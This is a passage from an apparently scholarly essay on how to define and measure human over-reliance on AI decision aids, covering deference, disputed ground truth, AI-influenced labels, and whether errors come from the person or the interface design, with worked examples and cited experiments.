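The argument about duty starts from autonomous weapons. Some philosophers object to these weapons because a machine can't appreciate the worth of the people it kills, so letting it decide fails to respect their dignity. These philosophers want a human to make a moral judgment before anyone dies. Jovchevski and colleagues extend this idea to other decisions with grave consequences, where they argue that having a human present is not enough if that person merely approves what the machine recommends.

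Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person in this role must be able to justify the decision with reasons about the case itself, such as the patient's symptoms. Someone who defers to the machine despite contrary evidence relies instead on its record of usually being right. They don't consider that record a sufficient justification when someone's fundamental interests are at stake. They suggest that an error made through such deference is morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system that people had openly authorised to decide.

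A patient might reasonably disagree. The program's record is also evidence about this patient's case, because it shows which answer is more likely to be right. If the doctor refused on principle to count it and kept every first answer, 800 patients would get the right answer instead of 900. It would be hard to justify the 100 additional wrong answers to those patients by saying that the doctor had the proper kind of reasons.

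Jovchevski and colleagues can avoid this conclusion because they don't require anyone to reject the machine's output. A doctor may follow it after critical reflection if they treat it as open to challenge and take ownership of the decision. Counting decisions therefore can't establish whether the doctor did their duty. Two doctors could follow the program in the same 200 disagreements, one after weighing each case and the other by habit, and their records would be identical. An investigator would have to find out why each doctor followed it.

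### Whether giving way can be rational

The most serious objection is that strong automation bias may just be sensible deference. An anonymous reviewer raised this objection about the 38 correct estimates that participants gave up in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Jovchevski and colleagues count these cases as strong automation bias, but the experiment didn't control for confidence, and participants who were unsure of their estimates may have had good reason to defer. If so, the only clear cases of strong automation bias would be those where people followed the machine despite being confident that it was wrong, and a sceptic might doubt that this happens.

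In reply, Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's actual abilities, however confident the person feels. But they also propose to judge calibration by whether the resulting decisions were correct, which brings back the problem of hindsight. A doctor who has no cue to when the program is wrong, and so follows it in all 260 disagreements, gives up 80 correct answers. Their method would seem to count all 80 as strong automation bias, yet this doctor trusts the program exactly as much as its record warrants, and no other policy would do better.

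Jovchevski and colleagues' second reply uses the example of a loan officer who thinks, without being confident, that a small-business applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with this kind of income, but defers to the system because it has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that if the decision proves wrong, it was biased, even though the officer lacked confidence in their own judgment.

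This is a good example of bias, but it doesn't show that deference is the problem. The officer knew that the system had seen few such applicants. That was a cue, like the note about the missing medicine, and a rational decision-maker would have given the system's rating less weight because of it. The officer was biased whether or not the applicant went on to repay the loan, since the same information was available either way. If the officer hadn't known about the training data, it would not be clear that deferring was a mistake.

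Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's past choices. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. So people do follow an AI system against a firm judgment of their own, which answers the sceptic's doubt. It is less clear whether they were biased. That depends on how accurate they had reason to think the AI's advice was, and whether they had grounds for trusting it more than an expert's.

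The remedies Jovchevski and colleagues recommend fit the rational standard better than their reply does. One is a "defeater", a feature that flags possible flaws in a system's output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, as the note about the missing medicine does. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that suggest another diagnosis. Either kind could give the doctor a new cue and so raise the best attainable score.

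The other remedy is a Reflection Machine, which asks questions instead of supplying answers. It might ask the doctor why the program made this recommendation, or what else could explain the symptoms. Asking a question doesn't alone change the best attainable score, but it may help a doctor who has half noticed a cue to use it properly. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that both remedies can fail through overuse. Doctors who see too many warnings may ignore them, and compulsory reflection can become a formality. Reflection Machines also need at least a little time, which some emergencies don't allow.

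### Reliance that people would endorse

Two AI companies have published guidance on reliance that considers more than accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and in that case relying on Claude is fine. It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

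In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced changes to the company's description of how its models should behave. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Reflection matters here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how a model should respond to a request the user might regret, such as sending an angry email. The model should consider how the user might react to relevant information or a chance to think, and can raise these points. But even if it expects the user to change their mind, it should leave the choice to them and not act as if they already had.

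The French technology site Clubic describes a more detailed example in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate dessert, ChatGPT should ask a simple question, and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask. This is an easy case because the user stated the preference in advance. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give little help with difficult cases.

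Endorsement on reflection could serve as a fifth reference standard, under which people over-rely if they would disown their reliance after thinking it through. Reliance can be excessive by this standard but not by the other four. Suppose a student on a programming course copies 50 pieces of code from Claude, all correct. The student scores better than they would alone, accepts no wrong advice, has little reason to check and makes the choice most likely to produce working code. But they may well regret copying the code if they took the course to learn programming, whereas a shop owner who needed the same code for a website probably wouldn't.

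Under this standard, loss of skill can also count as a harm, which a comparison with unaided performance tends to miss. The standard suits doctors less well, because a doctor might, on reflection, endorse accepting every suggestion unread in order to finish work on time, even though the patient bears most of the harm from a bad prescription.

### Whether endorsement can be measured

A researcher could first ask people how they want to use an AI system, then count how often they depart from that plan. If a student says they want explanations rather than finished code, then requests finished code in 30 of 100 sessions, those 30 are possible cases of over-reliance, though the student may have had good reasons for making exceptions.

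The researcher would therefore also have to show people a sample of their own sessions afterwards and ask whether they endorse what they did. The share they disown would be a rough rate of over-reliance. But their answers would depend on what they knew when they reflected. If the doctor in the invented record learned which suggestions were wrong, they would presumably disown accepting all 50 of the wrong suggestions they had followed. The same doctor might endorse every one of those decisions if asked about the policy of following the program when there is no reason to doubt it. To avoid judging by hindsight, the researcher would have to describe each case as it looked at the time, which again means deciding what information was available.

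People's answers might also depend on how the researcher prompts them to reflect. Suppose 70% of students endorse their reliance after reading the best arguments for it, and 40% of a similar group do so after reading the best arguments against it. If the arguments only ever move people in the intended direction, about 40% would endorse it either way and 30% would reject it either way. The remaining 30% would endorse it only after reading the arguments for it, so there may be no fact about what they would endorse "on reflection" until someone specifies the kind of reflection. A researcher could report these three shares instead of a single rate.

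Reliance might change the values people use to judge it. A student who has copied code for a year may no longer care about learning to program, and may endorse the copying for that reason. Asking the student the same question before and after that year would reveal such a change, but would not show which answer should count.

It would be easier to test how well the models predict endorsement. During a conversation, a model can only estimate what the user would think on reflection. Researchers could record that estimate, ask the user a week later, and count how often the answer matches. They would need to score two kinds of mistake separately, because wrongly predicting regret leads a model to pester people about choices they are happy with, and wrongly predicting approval leads it to let them become dependent in ways they would reject. Neither document shows how often these mistakes happen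 in practice. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

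## When the correct answer is disputed or shaped by the machine

All four main reference standards need a ground truth. Even the standard based on the best amount of checking needs one, because that amount depends on how often the aid is wrong. A penicillin allergy provides a fairly solid ground truth, but in many other decisions people disagree about the correct answer, the aid has influenced the answer key, or several answers are acceptable.

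### A shortlist that is unfair by one rule and fair by another

Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring example from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). A provider sells an AI system that selects job applicants for interview. The provider treats the system's output as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. By the provider's rule, an overseer who approves this shortlist has accepted a wrong output.

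The overseer may still reasonably judge the shortlist fair because the numbers are so small. The most even split of seven invitations between two groups of ten is four to three, so the rule would reject every possible shortlist of seven. If the system had invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very poor explanation for the gap.

The provider's rule doesn't bind the overseer either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act's duty to protect fundamental rights requires the overseer to consider EU non-discrimination law instead. Courts applying that law have so far relied more on context and their own intuition than on statistics.

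*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, so choosing a better statistic would not settle which answer is correct. Suppose a job requires a licence that five of the ten men and three of the ten women who apply hold. A system that invites exactly those eight people treats equally qualified applicants alike, but the women's selection rate is only 60% of the men's. To equalise the rates, it would have to invite women without the licence or leave out men who have it. Approving either shortlist would be over-reliance under one definition of fairness and correct reliance under the other.

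Langer and colleagues treat oversight as a signal detection task, in which overseers differ in how well they tell faulty outputs from sound ones and in how readily they report a fault. To score how well overseers detect unfairness, a researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. An overseer who consistently applied a different standard would seem unable to detect unfairness, even if they caught every output that was unfair by their own standard.

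The correct answer is even harder to establish for court rulings. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only another legal procedure can assess whether a ruling is correct. Suppose a judge follows an AI system's recommendation and an appeal court overturns the ruling. The reversal settles the case, but it shows only that the higher court disagreed, not that the judge relied too much on the system. If the appeal judges had consulted the same system, they might have upheld the ruling.

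### The same X-rays scored in four ways

Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that many medical diagnoses rest on a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. For example, doctors diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer, partly by the share of plasma cells in a patient's bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count, and in Gitau's view neither side is simply wrong.

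*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much borderline cases can affect conclusions about reliance. In the experiment, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI system, with the two sessions 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, students gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's verdict, its confidence and a heatmap, and then gave a final diagnosis.

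The X-rays came from a public repository, where they were labeled with osteoarthritis grades from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Baltay and colleagues used 25 images with grade 0 and 25 with grades 2 to 4, and left out grade 1, which means doubtful osteoarthritis. The AI was trained on other images and labels from the same repository. By the repository's labels, it was wrong on 15 of the 50 images, missing disease in eight and giving false alarms in seven.

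A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images again, without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's output or the students' answers. They discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final grade for each image. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. Of the 25 knees labeled healthy in the repository, the panel graded six as healthy, 14 as doubtful and five as diseased.

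The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels (p = 0.002). When they were scored against the panel's labels, on the 27 images the panel considered clear, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.18). The scores against the panel's labels are high partly because 21 of the 27 knees were diseased, so a student who always answered "diseased" would have scored 77.8%.

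The larger benefit came mostly from the 23 images that the panel found doubtful. By the repository's labels, seeing the AI's verdict led students to correct 184 wrong first diagnoses and abandon 59 correct ones, a net gain of 125. The doubtful images accounted for 90 of that gain.

Baltay and colleagues scored over-reliance by the traditional view, which ignores the first diagnosis and counts every wrong verdict that the student finally agreed with. The students' decisions are the same in every row of the table below, which combines the published rates with others calculated from the published counts:

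| Labels used for scoring | Images | AI wrong on | Over-reliance, share of all decisions | Share of wrong verdicts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository | 50 | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Panel, doubtful images left out | 27 | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |
| Panel, doubtful counted as healthy | 50 | 15 | 13.9% | 46% |
| Panel, doubtful counted as diseased | 50 | 20 | 20.9% | 52% |

The type of error also depends on how doubtful knees are classified. If they count as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases of over-reliance are false alarms that students accepted. If they count as diseased, all 533 cases are missed disease. Extraverted students were also significantly less accurate when scored against the repository's labels, but not when scored against the panel's.

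These results don't show that the panel's labels were right and the repository's wrong. On the full grading scale, the panel's first, independent grades had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The panel also gave higher grades on average, so its members may have been quicker to see disease. Much of the drop in the AI's apparent benefit came from leaving out the doubtful images, not from relabelling the others. On the same 27 images, the repository's labels also gave a small and statistically insignificant benefit. However, when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as either healthy or diseased, the benefit was again insignificant.

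An AI trained on a repository's labels might learn the mistakes in them, and students who copied those mistakes would then score as accurate. Baltay and colleagues found no sign of this. The AI's answers matched the repository's labels on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with those labels, and on 82% of the rest. But they had selected the images to balance the AI's errors, so the experiment can't show whether AI systems and their training labels usually share mistakes.

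### When the aid helps to write the answer key

The risk is more direct when people use an aid to produce the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label quotations from community discussions. In the main experiment, the workers matched 200 quotations about health and COVID-19 vaccination to 20 themes, such as mistrust or not wanting to catch the virus. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Only some workers saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4.

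GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the labels of people who worked without suggestions. The same output scored 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a model loses points both for applying wrong labels and for missing right ones.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Online workers found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decisions on data when working without the suggestions, and 19 when working with them. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a similar influence on expert annotators, whose agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

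Some of the suggestions may have improved the labels, since people often disagreed without them. But researchers can't use labels that the model influenced to judge whether its suggestions helped.

Such labels can also hide over-reliance. Suppose the prescribing program is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases, and a hospital makes its answer key by asking reviewers to approve or correct the program's verdicts. If the reviewers miss half of the mistakes, the key lists ten wrong verdicts as correct. A doctor who also accepts half of the mistakes, independently of the reviewers, over-relies ten times, but on average only five of these count as errors under the key. When the doctor rightly rejects a mistake that the reviewers approved, the rejection counts as under-reliance.

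More generally, let *p* be the share of cases in which the program is wrong, *a* the share of its mistakes that reviewers accept and *b* the share that doctors accept. The true rate of over-reliance is *pb*, but the measured rate is

*pb*(1 − *a*).

If reviewers are as easily misled as doctors, *a* = *b* and the measured rate is *pb*(1 − *b*), which falls as *b* rises above one half. With *p* at 20%, the measured rate is 5% if doctors accept half of the mistakes and 1.8% if they accept 90%. The hospital's measured rate would fall by almost two thirds while actual over-reliance nearly doubled. If the same persuasive mistakes fool both groups, the measured rate is even lower.

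Some researchers use the aid's own output to help determine the correct answer. According to a 2025 commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of cat and dog X-rays defined the correct reading as the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI system under evaluation. This is incorporation bias, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes as making a test part of its own reference standard, so that the test looks more accurate than it is.

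### Long answers that are partly right

A doctor who asks a language model to draft a discharge letter might get a draft that contains 40 statements, most of them correct, but omits something important. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures of reliance do not work for such a draft because they assume that a person receives one piece of advice and accepts or rejects it. Suppose a model recommends option A, and the user finds its argument convincing but chooses option B for another reason. An agreement rate would show no reliance, although the model influenced the user's thinking.

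Over-reliance is even harder to measure in conversation, because a model's early replies can affect how the user frames the problem and what they ask next. There may then be no independent first answer to compare with the final one.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance at several levels. Researchers could count the changes needed to turn the user's text into the final version (the edit distance), compare the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, or record which parts of an output the user accepts. In a conversation, they could track how much the user adopts from turn to turn and whether early suggestions anchor later decisions.

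These methods measure how much people rely on a model, but not whether they rely on it too much. Suppose one doctor corrects a wrong dose in the draft letter and changes nothing else, while another rewrites the opening paragraph and leaves the wrong dose. The second doctor changed more of the draft but missed the dangerous error. Scoring each statement separately would catch the wrong dose, but it would miss an allergy that the model left out, because there is no statement for the doctor to reject. To count omissions, researchers need a list of what the letter should contain, which is another ground truth.

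For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether people achieve what they want. Over-reliance then means relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. Under-reliance means failing without relying on the model when relying on it was the only way to succeed. For personal advice, researchers might have to wait days or weeks for the outcome.

This approach needs no answer key, but it means judging people in hindsight. Someone has over-relied, by this definition, if they follow sensible advice to join a company that unexpectedly collapses. Comparing average outcomes with a control group's would average out luck, but would not show which people relied on the model too much.

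### Substitutes for a ground truth

An independent panel that doesn't see the aid's output can keep the aid from influencing the answer key, but the panel may still lack the evidence it needs to determine the correct answer. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the correct answer came from people reading the same image as the AI, or its source was unclear. One commercial product detected 92.3% of the lesions that a panel saw on the same images, but only 47.9% of those that blinded readers found on three-dimensional scans.

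The scans are the better standard for deciding whether patients were harmed. But a dentist who accepts the AI's "healthy" result when the lesion is invisible on the X-ray has not ignored any available evidence. Expert readings of the same X-ray may be the better standard for judging whether the dentist over-relied on the AI, because they show what the dentist could have noticed.

Later events can also provide an answer that the aid didn't influence, such as a cancer that appears after a clear mammogram, but researchers have to look for these cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven linked negative screening results to a cancer registry. The other six reported only the cancers that screening detected, so they would not have counted cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, which are the omission errors that over-reliance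 would cause. Even complete follow-up can't show whether a tumour was visible at the time of the mammogram. In hiring, employers learn how well applicants perform only if they hire them.

Researchers who plant an error know the correct answer. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare such tests to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. Before running a test, an organisation therefore has to decide what counts as more effective. If speed matters, a quick draft with a small mistake may be better than what the person would have written alone, and accepting it would not be over-reliance. Where there is no clear threshold, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying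 severity.

Unannounced drills during real work are the most realistic, but a planted mistake can cause harm if nobody stops it in time. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to notice than the system's own, so the results may not predict how many real mistakes people would catch.

Drills don't resolve disputes about the correct answer either. A tester could make a hiring system overlook a licence in an applicant's file and see whether the recruiter notices, but to plant an unfair shortlist, the tester would first have to define fairness.

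Experts who agree may only be applying the same wrong standard. Their agreement is even weaker evidence of correctness if they have all seen the same suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels were applied by all five workers when they worked without suggestions, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Researchers should therefore measure agreement before the experts see the aid's output.

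Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the score. Gitau favours soft labels, which record how experts split instead of only the majority view. If three of five experts call a knee diseased, a student who accepts the AI's answer of "healthy" could get 0.4 of a point instead of zero. Scoring only the cases on which experts agree is simpler, but it leaves out hard cases, where over-reliance may be most common. In the knee experiment, the doubtful images accounted for a disproportionate share of the over-reliance measured with the repository's labels.

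*TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, recommends repeating the analysis with alternative labels. If the results show over-reliance under every defensible set of labels, a researcher can report it without deciding which set is right.

Scoring how people check a system's output doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A researcher can record whether a recruiter opened the rejected applicants' files without deciding who deserved an interview, or whether a judge read both sides' arguments without deciding who should have won. For language models, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether users open the sources a model cites.

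These records can reveal neglect, but they can't show that a decision was wrong or that someone who opened every file thought about its contents. In the life-support experiment, 11 students opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Speed is an even less reliable sign. In the knee experiment, students made about 19% of their unaided diagnoses in under three seconds, and a disproportionate number of these were easy cases.

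## Separating the person's part from the design's part

Data on what people check can show that a doctor never opened the allergy record, but not why. The doctor may have been careless, or the record may be two screens away, where hardly anyone opens it. The explanation a hospital accepts determines whether it orders more training or moves the record. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued for more than twenty years over whether terms like "complacency" help in choosing between these explanations.

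### Whether complacency explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They object that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad concept into parts that researchers can measure. They also argue that no result can prove such models wrong, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant for.

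Explaining a missed allergy by calling the doctor complacent is circular if the missed allergy is the only evidence of complacency. The label also ends the inquiry with the doctor, before anyone has examined the screen the doctor was using.

The history of automation bias gives some support to the complaint about falsification. Manzey and colleagues found students who had checked everything and still followed a wrong diagnosis, so they added inattentive checking to the forms of automation bias. This may well be a real discovery, but a concept is hard to refute when it covers people who don't look, people who look without noticing, and people who notice and defer.

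Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three related concepts: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Complacency is not one of the three. They argue that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiological signals and questionnaires, and that each is distinct from how well people perform. If they are right, explanations that use these concepts need not be circular. For example, an eye tracker can record how often operators look at a gauge during an hour without faults. If the operators who looked least later miss the most failures, the recordings have predicted the errors. The explanation can be refuted because the recordings could also have failed to predict them.

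Complacency can meet the same standard if researchers define it as Moray did, by comparing how often people check with how often they should. That definition doesn't require researchers to infer anyone's mental state, so it is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's recommendation to study the characteristics of people's performance instead. However, a low rate of checking doesn't show whose fault it is. The doctor may rarely open the allergy record because it takes eight clicks to reach. So even if Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens are right that such concepts are measurable, Dekker and Hollnagel can still be right that investigators use them to blame operators.

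The dispute continues. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) says the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique. It also defends the profession against newer critics, who cite evidence that measures of situation awareness correlate poorly with performance. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) now complain more broadly that the profession treats people as components of work systems, an analogy with machines that they trace back at least to Newton.

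*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later paper by Dekker, takes a position in between. It keeps the concept of situation awareness but attributes it to the whole system rather than one person. In the penicillin case, the database listed the allergy and the doctor knew which drugs were penicillins, but nothing connected the two pieces of information. This describes the failure well, but the hospital still has to decide whether to spend its money on the screen or on training.

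### Varying the people and the design together

An experiment can help separate the person's part in an error from the design's part. If most people make an error with one design and few make it with another, the design explains the difference. If people who use the same design differ widely in how often they make the error, something about the people contributes to it.

Researchers can measure both effects with a crossed experiment, in which every person works with every design. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be the error rate of person *i* with design *j*. Then

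*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *P*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ + *I*ᵢⱼ + luck,

where *μ* is the overall average, *P*ᵢ is how far this person's average lies from it, and *D*ⱼ is how far this design's average lies from it. The interaction, *I*ᵢⱼ, is how much better or worse this person does with this design than the other terms predict.

In this invented example, four doctors use two versions of the prescribing program. The percentages are the share of wrong suggestions that each doctor accepts, from so many cases that we can ignore luck:

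| Doctor | Allergy record two screens away | Allergy record beside the drug's name | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Ben | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Carla | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Dan | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Average | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The averages for the two designs are 20 percentage points above and below the overall average of 40%, and the doctors' averages are 10 points above and below it. We would expect Ana to accept 40 + 10 + 20 = 70% of wrong suggestions with the distant record. She accepts 75%, so the interaction is 5 points. It is also 5 points, up or down, for every other combination of doctor and design. Squaring these numbers gives variances of 400 for the design, 100 for the doctors and 25 for the interaction. The design accounts for 400/525, or 76%, of the variation, the doctors for 19% and the interaction for 5%.

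In this hospital, moving the record would help more than finding better doctors. Dan makes the fewest errors on the old screen, but still more than anyone makes on the new one, including Ben, who makes the most there.

The new screen helps Ana and Carla by 50 points but Ben and Dan by only 30, and this difference is the interaction. In real studies, the effect can even change direction, as in the mammography trial, where the software seemed to help weaker readers and hinder the best ones. When the interaction is large, it makes little sense to ask whether the person or the design caused the errors, because the combination did. Attributing errors to the combination partly answers Hollnagel and Dekker's complaint about treating people as components.

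The shares also depend on which people and designs the researchers chose. Suppose the hospital had compared two very similar screens, with average error rates of 42% and 38%, and the other terms had stayed the same. The design would then account for 4/129, or 3%, of the variation, and the doctors for 78%, even though the doctors hadn't changed. A manufacturer could make design look unimportant by testing only small changes, and a critic could make it look decisive by including a very bad screen. If researchers test only one design, they can't attribute any of the variation to design, even if every doctor fails with that one.

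A crossed experiment also needs a lot of data. If a doctor who accepts half of all wrong suggestions sees only 20 of them on each screen, the measured rate will typically be about 11 percentage points too high or too low, twice the size of the interaction in the example. Catching an error on one screen may make doctors more careful on the next, so the experimenters should vary the order of the screens.

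### What happens when the design changes

Many of the best-known experiments varied only the design. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two electronic checklists with a paper one in a simulation involving an engine shutdown. This appears to be the experiment mentioned earlier, in which, according to Aviation Today's *Blindly following the computer* (2000), crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine three times as often as pilots with paper checklists. If the crews were otherwise alike, pilot carelessness can't explain a gap that large.

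Mosier and colleagues suggest that some electronic checklists encourage crews to rely on the checklist's indication of the system's state instead of on the system itself, so the crews gather less information. Mosier and colleagues give the same warning about crews who carry out the steps from memory. The danger therefore seems to come from making a procedure automatic, whether through a computer or through a pilot's habits.

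Other experimenters varied how much of a decision the aid made. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had people make military command decisions. Some people had an aid that only organised information, while others had one of three aids that gave different levels of support for the decision itself. All the aids improved performance when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, people made worse decisions than people with no aid, and the loss was greatest with an aid that recommended a single best option.

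The pilots who dealt with simulated icing showed a similar pattern. Inaccurate information harmed their performance more when the display also recommended what to do. Many followed the wrong recommendation even though they could have felt from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong.

The more an aid does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this pattern to felling a tree, since a taller tree falls harder. Experiments can contradict this prediction, and Dekker and Hollnagel found that folk models lack predictions of this kind.

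One experiment contradicted the lumberjack idea, at least in part. Manzey and colleagues tested three aids that diagnosed the fault in the life-support system. One only diagnosed it, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed. Students with the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to return to manual work, as the idea predicts, but automation bias didn't depend on which aid the students had. Only 14 students used each aid, though. With groups that small, a measured error rate of 43% is uncertain by about 26 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect.

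In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people checked more when the aid would act on its own unless they vetoed it. Manzey and colleagues think the reason is unclear, because only the veto version had a fixed time interval. People may have checked more because they had a set period for checking, not because the aid was more automated.

Some design changes don't reduce errors. In the second flight-simulator experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every directive shown to half the participants, and it had no effect on their errors. By contrast, people whose aid varied in reliability caught far more of its failures without an on-screen reminder.

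Comparing error rates from separate experiments is a poor substitute for varying the design within one. In two studies with the life-support simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The participants, their training and other details can all change from one study to the next, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference.

### Accountability and training

An organisation can change how people behave without changing the people or the machine, for example by holding them accountable for their decisions. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

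Airline pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who worked on the 1998 pilot experiment described earlier, report that holding pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for their passengers, so being held accountable by an experimenter adds little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

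The researchers found the relationship between a sense of responsibility and fewer errors only in a later analysis, and it may not mean that the feeling prevents errors. A pilot who has just checked everything has good reason to describe themselves as accountable, so the feeling may be a result of the checking. The pilots' false memories of signs of fire are another reason for caution.

Training has mixed results as well. In the second flight-simulator experiment, explaining omission and commission errors to participants reduced their commission errors. But participants whom Skitka told that they *must* verify the aid's directives did not do significantly better than those told that they *could*.

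Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report in their paper on the experiment that none of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense because people can avoid omission errors only by monitoring constantly, and teaching them about the problem doesn't give them more time to look.

Commission errors still fell by a third. If the hospital could get the same reduction from a short course and chose not to run one, some of its doctors' apparent carelessness is the result of a management decision. This is one reason deployers' duties matter as well as providers'.

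Even so, the averages and standard deviations that Skitka reports imply that the training accounted for only about 7% of the variation in commission errors. The other 93% was among individuals and pairs who had received the same training. In the first experiment, the presence or absence of the aid accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in missed events. The two figures concern different kinds of error, but they illustrate how much the result depends on what researchers vary, since having an aid or not is a much larger change than hearing different instructions about it.

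### How much people differ with the same design

The first flight-simulator experiment shows personal differences well because all the aided students had the same screen, instructions and aid. Some of the spread in how many of the six wrong directives they followed is luck. If all 39 students in Skitka's results had had the same 65% chance of following each one, about three would have followed all six. Nine did, so the students probably differed in how inclined they were to follow the aid. The full distribution implies that their underlying rates had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so students within one standard deviation of the average would follow between about 42% and 88% of wrong directives.

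These differences may not be lasting traits. Each student took part once, and some may have understood the task as doing what the aid recommended. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). But they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so those who had followed the aid may just have been describing what they did.

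If proneness to complacency is a trait, a questionnaire given before the work should identify the people who have it. Researchers have tried this with the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes a study in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students who scored high on the scale monitored the automated system worse than those who scored low.

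The high scorers also did worse at tracking, which was not automated, so the scale may be measuring general inattention. People who neglect an automated task because they trust it should have more attention left for the manual one, and should therefore track at least as well as anyone else. The scale's correlations with questionnaires on everyday mental lapses (0.71) and proneness to boredom (0.60) also support this interpretation. Its link to complacency about automation in particular is therefore weak, and a hospital that used it to select doctors might get people who are more attentive in general but no more suspicious of the prescribing program.

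Expertise is a better-supported personal factor, since very experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But expertise is only partly personal, because the hospital decides who reads the images and how much practice they get without the AI.

### Measuring how much the person contributed

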